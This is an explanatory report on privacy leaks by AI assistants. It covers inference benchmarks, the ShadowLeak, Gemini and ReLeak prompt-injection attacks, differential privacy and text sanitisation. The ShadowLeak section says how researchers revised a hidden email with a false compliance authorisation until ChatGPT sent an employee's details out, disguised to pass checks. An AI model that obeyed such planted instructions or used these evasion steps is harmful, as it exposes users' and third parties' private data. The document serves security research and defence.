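Most of these tests checked whether the assistant's replies stated a protected fact, which Das and colleagues call explicit leakage. Implicit leakage happens when no reply states the fact but the replies contain enough clues to infer it with confidence. In one of their insurance conversations, the assistant mentioned that the patient took sertraline, an antidepressant. It never gave a diagnosis, but the attacker correctly inferred depression. Prescriptions and appointments look like routine details to someone processing a claim, and searching the replies for the word "depression" would not detect the leak.

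To measure such leaks, the researchers had the attacker guess the patient's mental health condition repeatedly from altered copies of the conversation. They counted a leak if the attacker made the same correct guess at least 90% of the time, or if the condition was stated explicitly. By this measure, one version of the attacker learned the condition of 70% of patients.

Some of those guesses may have been partly lucky, because depression and anxiety are common and an attacker who always guesses them will often be right. The attacker also attributed a condition to every patient who had none, sometimes because the assistant had discussed depression in general terms. The success rate does not show these mistakes, but a false diagnosis in an insurer's notes could harm a patient as much as a true one.

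*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests for leaks without an attacker and controls for chance. It combines ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes (including diabetes, pregnancy, religion and money trouble) and ten routine messages for an assistant to answer, such as a request for details for a hotel booking. Without the implausible combinations, this makes 950 cases. The assistant reads the user's stored history and drafts a reply. A separate model then reads only the reply and guesses something private about the user.

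In the leading example, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes through a travel coordinator at work. The assistant's reply never mentions diabetes, but it asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, neither of which the coordinator had asked about. The coordinator could easily guess the user's condition from these requests.

The researchers counted only cases in which the task could be done without accommodating the attribute. They also had the assistant answer from the same history with the sensitive records removed, and subtracted how often the guesser still named the attribute. The table gives the share of cases in which the reply stated the attribute and the share in which the guesser's first guess was right. A stated attribute is easy to guess, so the second share includes most of the cases in the first.

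| Model | Stated, ordinary instruction | Guessed, ordinary instruction | Stated, privacy instruction | Guessed, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

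An instruction not to overshare nearly eliminated explicit leaks for four of the five models, but was less effective at preventing clues. GPT-6.1 Sol never named an attribute when given this instruction, yet the guesser still identified an attribute in about a fifth of cases. More reasoning also reduced explicit leaks more than correct guesses. Under the ordinary instruction, when GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the share of cases in which it stated an attribute fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, while the share in which the guesser was correct fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

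Removing the name of the condition from the user's stored history also made little difference. Huang and colleagues rewrote the records so that, for instance, a tax document listed insulin and glucose monitors without mentioning diabetes. Under the privacy instruction, the guesser was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% for the original records. The model drafting the reply could evidently also infer the condition, and it planned the user's trip accordingly.

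It is debatable whether all of these count as leaks. Some people with diabetes would gladly let a travel coordinator guess their condition in return for a suitable breakfast. Huang and colleagues count the guess as a violation because the user never chose to share the information, and they point out that the assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine, or check with the user first. Their figures also describe a worst case, because they generated five replies for each test case and counted a leak if any of the five gave the attribute away. The guesser was also told to look for private facts, which most hotel clerks would not do.

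### Why the rates cannot be ranked

No single table could rank these models by safety, because a model's position depends on what the researchers asked it to do. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest leak rate of the twelve combinations that Guo and colleagues tested, but under the ordinary instruction it had the lowest rate of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested. Grok-3 committed nearly twice as many violations as GPT-5 on the errands that Fu and colleagues set, but when Gomaa and colleagues attacked both models on travel planning, the attacks succeeded 88.51% of the time against GPT-5 and 67.97% of the time against Grok-3.

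The percentages also have different denominators. GPT-5's 27.83% violation rate is a share of errands, while its 11.21% leakage rate, measured on the same replies, is a share of private items. When Fu and colleagues put more items into each errand, the violation rate rose and the leakage rate fell, because the assistant had more chances to leak something but disclosed a smaller share of the items. Das and colleagues count people whose secret leaked at any point in up to 100 exchanges, which gives a higher figure than counting replies would. In the mixed-request test, an email to an outsider counts even if it contains nothing private.

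The choice of cases matters at least as much. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another assistant had leaked, which made high rates likely, whereas Fu and colleagues did not select errands in this way. That alone could explain why GPT-6 Astra's 36.9% is higher than the older GPT-5's 27.83%, so the two numbers are not evidence that OpenAI's models have become worse at protecting data.

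## A deceptive work email tested against ChatGPT

The experiments described so far used simulated applications and tasks that researchers had written. In June 2025, the security company Radware reported a similar attack on a commercial product, OpenAI's ChatGPT. Radware's researchers wrote an email that looked like routine office business and claimed in it that ChatGPT had permission to process an employee's details. ChatGPT then sent those details to a server the researchers controlled. In March 2026, OpenAI published part of the email as an example of how attackers now deceive assistants, and reported that it had worked 50% of the time in testing.

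### What Radware demonstrated

Radware's technical report *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading websites and documents before writing a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that it can also draw on their emails. The test inbox contained a genuine-looking HR email with an employee's name and address. It also contained the attacker's email, which told ChatGPT to send those details to an outside web address, supposedly as part of a compliance check. An attacker can hide such instructions in invisible text, so a person who opens the email notices nothing odd.

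In the test, the attack began only when the user asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to go through that day's emails and check every source that might have information about the process for new employees. ChatGPT read both emails, took the name and address from one, and sent them to the destination given in the other. The user did not have to open the attacker's email, click a link or approve anything.

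OpenAI's 50% figure applies to that one request, which was broad and on the same subject as the attacker's email. An attacker can't choose what the user asks, so the success rate against an arbitrary user was probably lower. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI advises people to give its browser agent specific instructions, because a vague request makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent.

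Radware reports a higher success rate than OpenAI, saying that its final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. Radware's shorter advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), says that a simple version worked about half the time, and that results improved considerably once the researchers added urgency and a more official-looking web address. Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version the day after its first report, so OpenAI may have quoted the rate for the earlier one. This explanation is uncertain because the passage that OpenAI printed already includes the compliance story. Neither company says how many times it ran the test, and both figures describe ChatGPT before the fix.

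Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Neither company explains what the fix changed. Radware sells protection for AI agents and so benefits from alarming results, but OpenAI confirmed the flaw.

Neither company reports that anyone used the attack on a real user. *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, likewise describes harm that could have happened. However, the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not from the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network would have seen no sign of a theft. OpenAI was in the best position to look for earlier thefts, but does not say in its article whether it did.

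### The false authorisation

Nissenbaum's five parameters show what the attacker misrepresented.

| Parameter | According to the email | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, on a task from a colleague | The assistant, on a task from an outsider |
| Receiver | A compliance system | A server controlled by the attacker |
| Subject | An employee | The same employee |
| Information type | Name and address, supposedly public | Name and address from an HR email |
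| Transmission principle | A compliance check that the assistant was authorised to perform | No authorisation to send the data anywhere |

Several entries are false, but the most important is the transmission principle. The user had authorised ChatGPT to read emails and write a report, not to send an employee's details to anyone. If the company really had authorised a compliance check, sending the details to its compliance system could have been appropriate. The lie about the receiver made the disclosure dangerous. But the user had never mentioned a compliance check, so ChatGPT had a reason to stop even without knowing who owned the server.

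Users seldom list every step of a task, and someone who asks for research expects the assistant to follow links. The false authorisation exploited this by presenting an extra step as already approved. The leaked details belonged to an employee rather than the user, and that employee may never have agreed to let ChatGPT read them.

The email combined this false story with explicit instructions to the assistant, so it was both context hijacking and an ordinary prompt injection. The 50% therefore does not show how often the false claim would have worked alone.

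### Deceiving the model and getting the data out

Radware's early attempts failed. ChatGPT refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address. It also refused when the researchers pretended the user had asked for the transfer, because it detected the inconsistency.

The researchers later concluded that convincing the model the task was legitimate was "relatively easy" but getting it to act was harder. Deep Research treated the unfamiliar address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. In some later attempts it opened the address but left out the personal data. The attack became reliable once the researchers persuaded the model to disguise the data, supposedly as a security measure. Radware believes that the software carrying out the model's requests then received only a string of characters that looked harmless.

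The technical flaw was that Deep Research could send data to any web address without asking the user. According to Radware, ChatGPT already limited the addresses from which it displayed images, which earlier attacks on assistants had used to extract data. The researchers found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research opened on its own.

A developer can block a route like this without making the model better at recognising lies, so the same deception may work through another feature. Radware later found a second flaw in ChatGPT that needed no click from the user. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), another entry in the OECD's monitor, describes how the attack exploited newer features, including the assistant's memory, and reports that OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025.

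### Why filters struggle with such an email

Some companies place a filter, or "AI firewall", between an assistant and the outside world to catch malicious messages. OpenAI argues that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because catching one would require detecting a lie without the facts needed to check it.

The central claim in Radware's email was that the assistant had authorisation. The filter could not verify this from the email, because it depended on what the user and the company had decided. As with the refund email, blocking every message that made such a claim would also block honest ones.

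This argument is strongest for the email's claim of permission, since a filter could have looked for other features, such as hidden text or repeated assurances addressed to the assistant. Radware recommends removing invisible text before an assistant reads an email, but considers this much less effective when an attacker manipulates a trusted assistant. In its advisory, Radware adds that an attacker can phrase the same malicious request to a language model in endless ways, whereas attacks on databases follow a limited set of patterns. OpenAI's article gives no detection rates to support its argument against filters.

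### Source-sink analysis and Safe Url

OpenAI therefore tries to limit the damage when a deception succeeds. It uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In Radware's attack, the source was the inbox, which anyone could write to, and the sink was the ability to open web addresses. An email assistant has to read incoming mail, so a developer has more freedom to restrict the sink.

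Opening a web page sends the page's full address to the website. If an attacker gets an assistant to add someone's name to that address, the name will appear in the website's records.

OpenAI defends against this with Safe Url. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, it checks whether that exact address is in an index of addresses found on the public web. The crawler that finds them, a program that scans web pages, has no access to users' conversations or accounts. An address that was already public is much less likely to contain a user's private data. If there is no match, ChatGPT either tries another website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

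OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites insufficient because many reputable sites can redirect visitors to other sites. Strict lists would also cause frequent false alarms, which can teach people to approve warnings without reading them.

Safe Url should stop an attack like Radware's, or at least reveal it to the user, even if the email deceives the model. A web address containing an employee's details is unlikely to appear in a public index. Disguising the details would not help the attacker, because Safe Url compares the whole address with the index and does not need to recognise personal data. These conclusions are based on Safe Url's design, as OpenAI does not report testing it against the email.

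OpenAI promises only that the protection prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, not that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. When ChatGPT asks for approval, the user has to detect the lie, and someone busy with HR paperwork might well approve a supposed compliance check. Some warnings will also concern useful links. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a car search link that reveals that the user lives in London. If a website has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks for confirmation for every link to that site.

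Checks on outgoing data are less helpful when the task requires sending personal information. In the restaurant-booking experiment, the attacker received the data in the assistant's reply, and a proper reply would also have contained personal details. Asking the user to approve every such reply could prevent some leaks, but the user would have to make many of the decisions they had hoped to delegate.

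### The evidence that most attacks fail

OpenAI says that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT send out secrets fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. It doesn't give the number of attempts, the refusal rate or a breakdown by model. Some successful attacks may also have gone unnoticed.

Radware's early failures support the statement to some extent, since ChatGPT refused the crude versions of the email. But the researchers eventually succeeded by revising it. A model can therefore have a high refusal rate across all attempts but a low one for the best attacks, which a determined attacker would use.

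OpenAI's own testing suggests that refusals do not stop every attack. The company trained a language model to attack its browser agent by trying a message in simulation, observing the response and revising the message. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) presents this as a way to find and patch weaknesses before criminals exploit them. Nolan reports that the attacking model could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told her that such testing catches obvious failures but does not settle whose instructions an agent should follow.

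### Similar demonstrations against Gemini and Copilot

Researchers have since published attacks on two other widely used assistants. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from another security company, SafeBreach, describes an attack on Google's voice assistant through notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. When the user asked Gemini to read their notifications, it also read instructions the attacker had put in a message.

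Google had already added protections against this kind of attack, and Gemini refused every time the researcher tried an older technique. He then found a way to make a user's "yes" to what they thought was an ordinary question look, in the conversation record, like approval of the attacker's action. The transmission principle was false, as in the ChatGPT case, but here the attacker faked the user's consent directly.

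The researcher used this method to open smart windows and save false information in Gemini's long-term memory. In a separate demonstration, he made a phone join a Zoom call and stream live video. That attack also depended on a technical weakness in Gemini, which checked whether a web address was safe but then followed it to a different destination. These demonstrations mainly show unauthorised actions, not the extraction of stored data, and SafeBreach gives no overall success rate.

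SafeBreach reported its findings on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. Filters such as this classifier can therefore help against known attacks, even if they cannot verify a new claim of permission.

The Microsoft case, ReLeak, is closer to Radware's. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato AI Labs found three ways to make Copilot leak confidential work data. In each, an attacker sent an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot retrieved when the user later asked an ordinary work question. The published accounts describe planted instructions but no specific false claim of permission, so ReLeak is clearer evidence of prompt injection than of context hijacking.

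All three versions began with a malicious email but used different technical flaws to get the data out.

| Route out of Copilot | What failed | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran | Isolation from the internet | 17 September 2026 |
| Documents that Copilot created | Background processing contacted an outside server | 11 November 2026 |
| Images in Copilot's answers | Microsoft's Bing service passed data to an outside server | 15 November 2026 |

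Microsoft rated the code flaw critical, scoring its severity 8.6 out of 10. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Microsoft had promised in its documentation that this environment allowed no network traffic in or out. In tests of the document flaw, data leaked even if the employee never opened the document. It left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, so a user watching the chat would have missed it.

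When Cato published its findings on 3 December 2026, it said it knew of no affected customers or real attacks. Researchers built the ReLeak attacks and had reported them to Microsoft months before the press coverage, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" to steal data from victims. SafeBreach likewise describes demonstrations and reports no real victims.

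The researchers behind ReLeak had disclosed an earlier Copilot flaw, EchoLeak, in June 2025. Faisal reports their view that Copilot still could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Copilot had also gained abilities, such as creating files and running code, that gave attackers more ways to get data out.

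## Differential privacy applied to one person's record

A filter cannot reliably tell an honest request from a false one, so a developer might prefer a protection that works the same way whoever is asking. Differential privacy does, and its guarantee holds however much computing power attackers have and whatever else they know. Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced it in 2006, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have used it. But its inventors designed it for publishing results about many people, and an assistant usually has to answer questions about one person.

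### The definition

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) illustrates the idea with a smoker whose records are part of a medical study. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the smoker's insurer raises his premiums. Dwork and Roth argue that the study has not leaked his information, because the researchers would have reached the same conclusion without him. Differential privacy limits how much including his record can change the results, but it does not limit what people can learn about smokers in general.

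Formally, a computation *M* is differentially private if, for all data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and for every set *S* of possible results,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

- *D* and *D′* could be a hospital's records with and without one particular patient. Either can come first, so the limit applies in both directions.
- *M* must involve some randomness, such as a random number added to a count.
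- *S* is any group of results, such as "a count above 300", and P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the probability that the result falls in that group.
- ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. Since e is about 2.718, ε = 1 allows a factor of 2.7 and ε = 10 a factor of about 22,000. At ε = 0 the result would not depend on the data at all, which would make it useless.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure.

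Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, show why δ has to be tiny. A program that picked one of *n* patients at random and published that patient's entire record could satisfy the definition with δ just above 1/*n*. Developers therefore set δ far below 1/*n*. They typically choose an ε below 1 for simple statistics but often accept 10 when training neural networks.

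### Ten thousand patients or one

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients wants to publish how many of them take a certain drug, and the true number is 300. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. At ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, and the noisy count is within three of the true one 95% of the time. Readers learn from the noisy count that about 3% of the patients take the drug, but very little about any one patient.

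This is the central form of differential privacy, in which a trusted organisation holds the true records and adds noise only to what it publishes. In the local form, each person adds noise to their own data before sending it. As OpenDP's *The Local Model* explains, this protects people who don't trust the organisation, but it can make the totals less accurate.

The best-known local method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with sensitive questions. In the version that Karmitsa and colleagues describe, each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for people whose true answer is no. The ratio of these probabilities is three, so ε is the natural logarithm of three,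 or about 1.1.

At ε = 1, each person tells the truth 73% of the time. If all 10,000 patients answered this way, the hospital could correct for the false answers, because it knows how common they are. But its estimate of the total would have a standard deviation of about 96 people, compared with 1.4 in the central form.

When a third party asks an assistant about its user, the data set has only one patient. The true count is 0 or 1, so even the central form's small error is larger than the count itself. Rounding the noisy count to 0 or 1, whichever is closer, would give the right answer about 70% of the time. Randomised response does slightly better, at 73%. *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that randomised response is the best possible method for a yes-or-no answer when both answers need equal protection.

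### The doctor and the impostor get the same answer

If 3% of patients take the drug and the assistant's answers are true 73% of the time, a single "yes" raises the chance that its user takes the drug to only about 8%, because most "yes" answers would come from patients who don't. This protects well against someone who pretends to work at a doctor's office. But a real doctor's office would learn no more, because the noise does not depend on who is asking.

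Better engineering cannot fix this, because differential privacy sets the same limit on what an answer reveals to every recipient. At ε = 1, an answer can multiply a recipient's estimate of the odds that the user takes the drug by at most 2.7. Loosening that limit enough for the doctor to learn the truth would let the impostor learn it too.

The assistant does even worse when it has to name a drug. With 1,000 possible drugs, each must remain a plausible answer whichever one the user takes. By the definition, the chance of naming the right drug, averaged over all the drugs, is at most e^ε / (e^ε + 999).

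| ε | Yes-or-no answer is true | Named drug is the true one, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% |

At ε = 1 the assistant would almost always give the doctor the wrong drug, which could be dangerous if anyone acted on it. At ε = 10 the answer would be right 96% of the time, for an impostor as well as for the doctor. No value in between gives the doctor a reliable answer while keeping the truth from an impostor. At ε = 7, for instance, both would get the right drug about half the time.

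The protection also weakens if the attacker can ask again, because the ε values of separate private computations on the same data add up. Eleven yes-or-no answers to the same question, each with fresh noise at ε = 1, amount to ε = 11, and the majority answer will be right about 95% of the time. The assistant could prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and repeating it, but then the doctor could not get a better answer by asking again either. The values also add up across questions about different facts. If an assistant answered questions about all 26 fields of a profile from the restaurant-booking experiment at ε = 1 each, the total would be 26.

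### Private training protects the training data

Developers of language models mostly use differential privacy in training, where there are many records. Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025 with one billion parameters, was then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start.

In ordinary training, a program repeatedly shows the model a batch of text and adjusts its parameters to make that text more likely. Private training caps how much each piece of text can influence an adjustment and then adds random noise. The noise would drown out the signal from a small batch, so Google's VaultGemma team used batches of about 518,000 pieces of text and made 100,000 adjustments (*VaultGemma*, 2025).

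The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. The team tested the model by giving it 50-token openings from about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of this text, even approximately, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text. This is strong evidence that the method works against this kind of leak.

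The guarantee applies to sequences, not to people or documents. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For a group of *k* records, the limit rises from ε to *k*ε, so a short document that appeared seven times would have a guarantee of only ε = 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million.

This protection also made the model less capable. The VaultGemma team considers the model about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had both models write encyclopaedia articles and checked their claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's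 claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%.

None of this protects a medication list that a developer later puts in the prompt, because *D* in the definition is the training data, which does not include the list. The assistant's reply depends on the trained model, the user's data *U* and the third party's question *q*. Private training limits only how much the reply can change when one training sequence changes, so the reply can still depend on *U* to any degree. An assistant built on VaultGemma could send the whole list to every restaurant it contacted without violating the guarantee, and a smaller ε would not prevent this.

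A developer could instead leave the list out of the prompt and train the model on it with differential privacy. The model would then probably not learn the list at all, so it could not give it to the impostor or to the doctor. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, but the result is expected, since differential privacy prevents a model from depending on individual records.

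### Where one person's record ends

Even for training data, the guarantee may protect users less than they expect. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that language lacks the clear boundaries between records that differential privacy needs. A hospital's table has one row per patient, but in a collection of messages someone has to decide whether a record is a word, a sentence, a document or everything one person wrote.

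Words and sentences are usually too small to treat as records, because removing one seldom removes a secret. Treating everything a user wrote as one record is more sensible, but it still fails when other people write about the same thing. In one of the paper's examples, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave Bob's message to Charlie, which also reveals the divorce. A model could therefore satisfy the privacy guarantee for each user and still learn about the divorce.

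The formal protection weakens as more people discuss a secret. If a secret appears in the messages of ten people and the guarantee for each is ε = 1, the guarantee for all ten together is ε = 10. Exposing the secret can still do harm even though ten people already know it. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publishing.

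They would prefer "secret-level" privacy, in which adding or removing any one secret would barely affect the model. But a developer would have to identify each secret and everything that refers to it, and differential privacy is attractive largely because it avoids that task. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating artificial data to replace sensitive text such as medical notes, takes a similar view. It recommends treating all of a user's data as one record where possible, but accepts that some secrets can still leak.

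Brown and colleagues agree that the guarantee holds however the records are related, and that it is useful when a secret stays within one person's data, as a search history often does. They also note that trained models often leak less than the formal limit allows, whereas randomised response leaks exactly as much as its ε permits. This is one reason why ε = 10 may be tolerable in training but not for a single answer about a drug.

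Their objection concerns training, but the same problem applies to the inbox an assistant reads, which is full of other people's secrets, such as the employee's address in Radware's test of ChatGPT. Brown and colleagues suggest training models on text intended for the public and then adapting them to a user's private data, provided that only that user uses the adapted model. An assistant that writes to restaurants and doctors on the user's behalf does not meet this condition. Brown and colleagues observe that people who deal with outsiders keep secrets by judging whom to tell, not by forgetting what they know.

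### Varying the noise

Differential privacy need not treat all data alike. Acharya and colleagues let a designer choose a separate ε for each pair of possible values. In one example, a survey asks whether people have ever used drugs, and only "yes" needs protection. Everyone who has used drugs says yes, as do some people who haven't, so a "yes" could come from either group. Anyone who says no is revealed as someone who hasn't used drugs. Such schemes need less data. When only a few values are sensitive, the number of people required for an accurate estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible values, rather than with its square as in ordinary local differential privacy.

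Another version hides where in a city a person is, but not which city. A designer could treat drugs similarly, dividing the 1,000 drugs into 50 classes of 20 and hiding only which drug within the class the user takes. At ε = 1 the assistant would name the right drug 12.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the classes. That is still far too low for a doctor, and an impostor would always learn the class, which for HIV drugs may be the real secret. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that these methods also assume structured data, and an inbox is unstructured.

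Dinh and Fioretto (2023), in *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, apply the idea to training. They train a detector to recognise passages that may lead up to a secret, and add noise only when the model learns from those passages. In their tests on a very small language model, this hid a planted bank code better than ordinary private training and did less damage to the model's predictions. But the formal guarantee depends on the detector, because δ cannot be lower than the share of sensitive passages it misses. Their detector found more than 98% of reworded versions of the planted secret. Missing 2% would mean a δ of at least 0.02, about 180 million times VaultGemma's. Like VaultGemma's training, the method protects only the training data.

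In these methods, "context" means which values are sensitive or which words surround a secret, not who is asking or why. A developer could account for who is asking by giving doctors exact answers and everyone else noisy ones. But an impostor who used context hijacking to pass as a doctor would get the exact answer. The noise would affect only people the assistant had already recognised as having no right to the list, and the assistant could refuse to answer them instead.

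### Rewriting the prompt

Differential privacy can also apply to the prompt. A program on the user's device replaces words or phrases at random before sending the text to a language model, so that the result could have come from many different prompts. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach, which is meant for users who distrust the company running the model or fear that somebody will intercept their messages.

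Whoever applies the method must decide which prompts should be hard to tell apart. If the program protects each word separately, the rest of the text may still reveal the secret, and the formal limit for the whole text is weak. A 200-word prompt with ε = 1 for each word has a combined ε of 200. If the program protects the entire conversation as one unit, it must add so much noise that the model's answer may be useless. Programs also tend to compare texts by converting them to lists of numbers, and two texts with similar numbers may differ in meaning.

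In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, the program replaces the name of a drug with that of a similar drug, so nobody can be sure which one the user takes. But the substitute may still reveal the illness, since similar drugs often treat the same condition.

The loss of accuracy is acceptable for some purposes. One of their invented users wants a rough training plan for a marathon and will check the details anyway, so a slightly altered prompt does little harm. An assistant asking for film recommendations could likewise overstate the user's age by a few years without much harm. They consider the loss unacceptable for a company summarising confidential reports, or for someone who wants help with personal emails. They reason from the method and report no measurements of their own. None of the 11 publicly available prompt-privacy tools they examined uses differential privacy, although many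 academic papers do, so developers may have reached a similar conclusion.

Rewriting the record would stop some context hijacking. If the assistant only ever received a false drug name, an impostor could not trick it into revealing the true one. But the assistant would also give the false name to the doctor. Some privacy tools restore the original details in the model's reply, which would give the doctor the true name, but a tool that did this for every outgoing message would also give it to the impostor. To restore the name only for the doctor, the system would have to determine whether the request was genuine.

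Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, writes that analysts who want the benefits of differential privacy must accept that they can never access the raw data directly. Dwork and Roth write that questions about specific individuals "cannot be safely answered with accuracy". A doctor's office that requests a medication list is asking about a specific individual and needs an accurate answer. The guarantee of differential privacy still holds here, but it limits how much any recipient can learn from a result about one person's record, whereas the assistant has to decide whether this recipient should learn what the record contains.

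## Removing identifiers from medical notes and chat logs

Hospitals and companies usually protect sensitive text by removing, masking or rewriting the sensitive parts before they share the text or send it to a language model. Researchers call this sanitisation, and it is simpler than differential privacy. It aims to stop recipients from learning whose text it is or what it originally contained.

### Masking, rewriting and synthetic text

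The oldest programs search for patterns. An email address or a US social security number has a predictable form, so a short rule can find it, but a name can look like any other word. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four programs on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. The program that used only rules caught 88.9% of the details and missed all 100 referees' names. The other three, including one built on Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio, also used a model trained to recognise names, and they caught everything. But these CVs were easy because they all had the same layout and used only five different referee names.

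The programs replace each detail with a numbered placeholder, such as "person 1", so that a language model can still tell people apart. The company's own software can then restore the true values. The fastest of the programs with a name model took about 13 milliseconds per CV, while the language model typically took nine seconds to respond.

Identifiers are harder to remove from real medical notes. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) combined rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model that runs on a single graphics card, so the text doesn't have to leave the hospital. This combination found 98.9% of 889 identifiers in nurses' notes from intensive care, but only a little over half of the passages it marked were identifiers, so it also removed a lot of ordinary text. A more selective version found 96.5%, and 83.2%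 of the passages it marked were identifiers. In an earlier test, Burkin had the language model check its own findings, and it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

Masking changes only the marked characters. According to *RedactionBench* (2026), this needs little computing power, so it can run on the user's device. A language model can instead rewrite the text in more general terms, for example by changing "my husband" to "my partner". In one such method, a model repeatedly guesses the writer's age, occupation and other attributes from the text and rewrites it to make those guesses harder. *SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces true values with realistic false ones, because placeholders can make a question hard to understand. It restores the true values before the user sees the model's answer.

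A hospital can also train a language model on its private records, use it to write synthetic ones, and release only those. No synthetic record belongs to a real patient, and some researchers have assumed that this alone gives some privacy.

### An adversary who knows three facts

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on two datasets, MedQA and WildChat. MedQA consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with a description of a patient. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT.

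The researchers imagined an adversary who has the sanitised collection and knows three facts about someone in it, perhaps from social media or personal acquaintance. They picked three facts at random from each person's original record and reworded them, because an acquaintance would not know the record's exact wording. A search program then chose the sanitised record that best matched those facts. A language model compared this record with the original, one claim at a time, and rated each original claim as the same, similar or unsupported.

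The average rating gives a privacy score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the chosen record supports none of the original claims. The table shows one minus this score, which measures how much information the adversary could still infer. It also shows how often a language model answered the exam questions correctly using the sanitised notes, and how GPT-4o rated the quality of the text.

| Treatment of the MedQA notes | Still inferable | Exam questions correct | Text quality (1 to 5) |
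|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% | 3.79 |
| Microsoft's Azure tool masks identifiers | 74% | 67% | 3.27 |
| A model removes details, then paraphrases | 67% | 67% | 3.67 |
| A model guesses attributes and rewrites, three times | 47% | 62% | 3.05 |
| A detector finds personal disclosures, a model generalises them | 45% | 62% | 2.84 |
| Synthetic notes | 48% | 61% | 3.48 |
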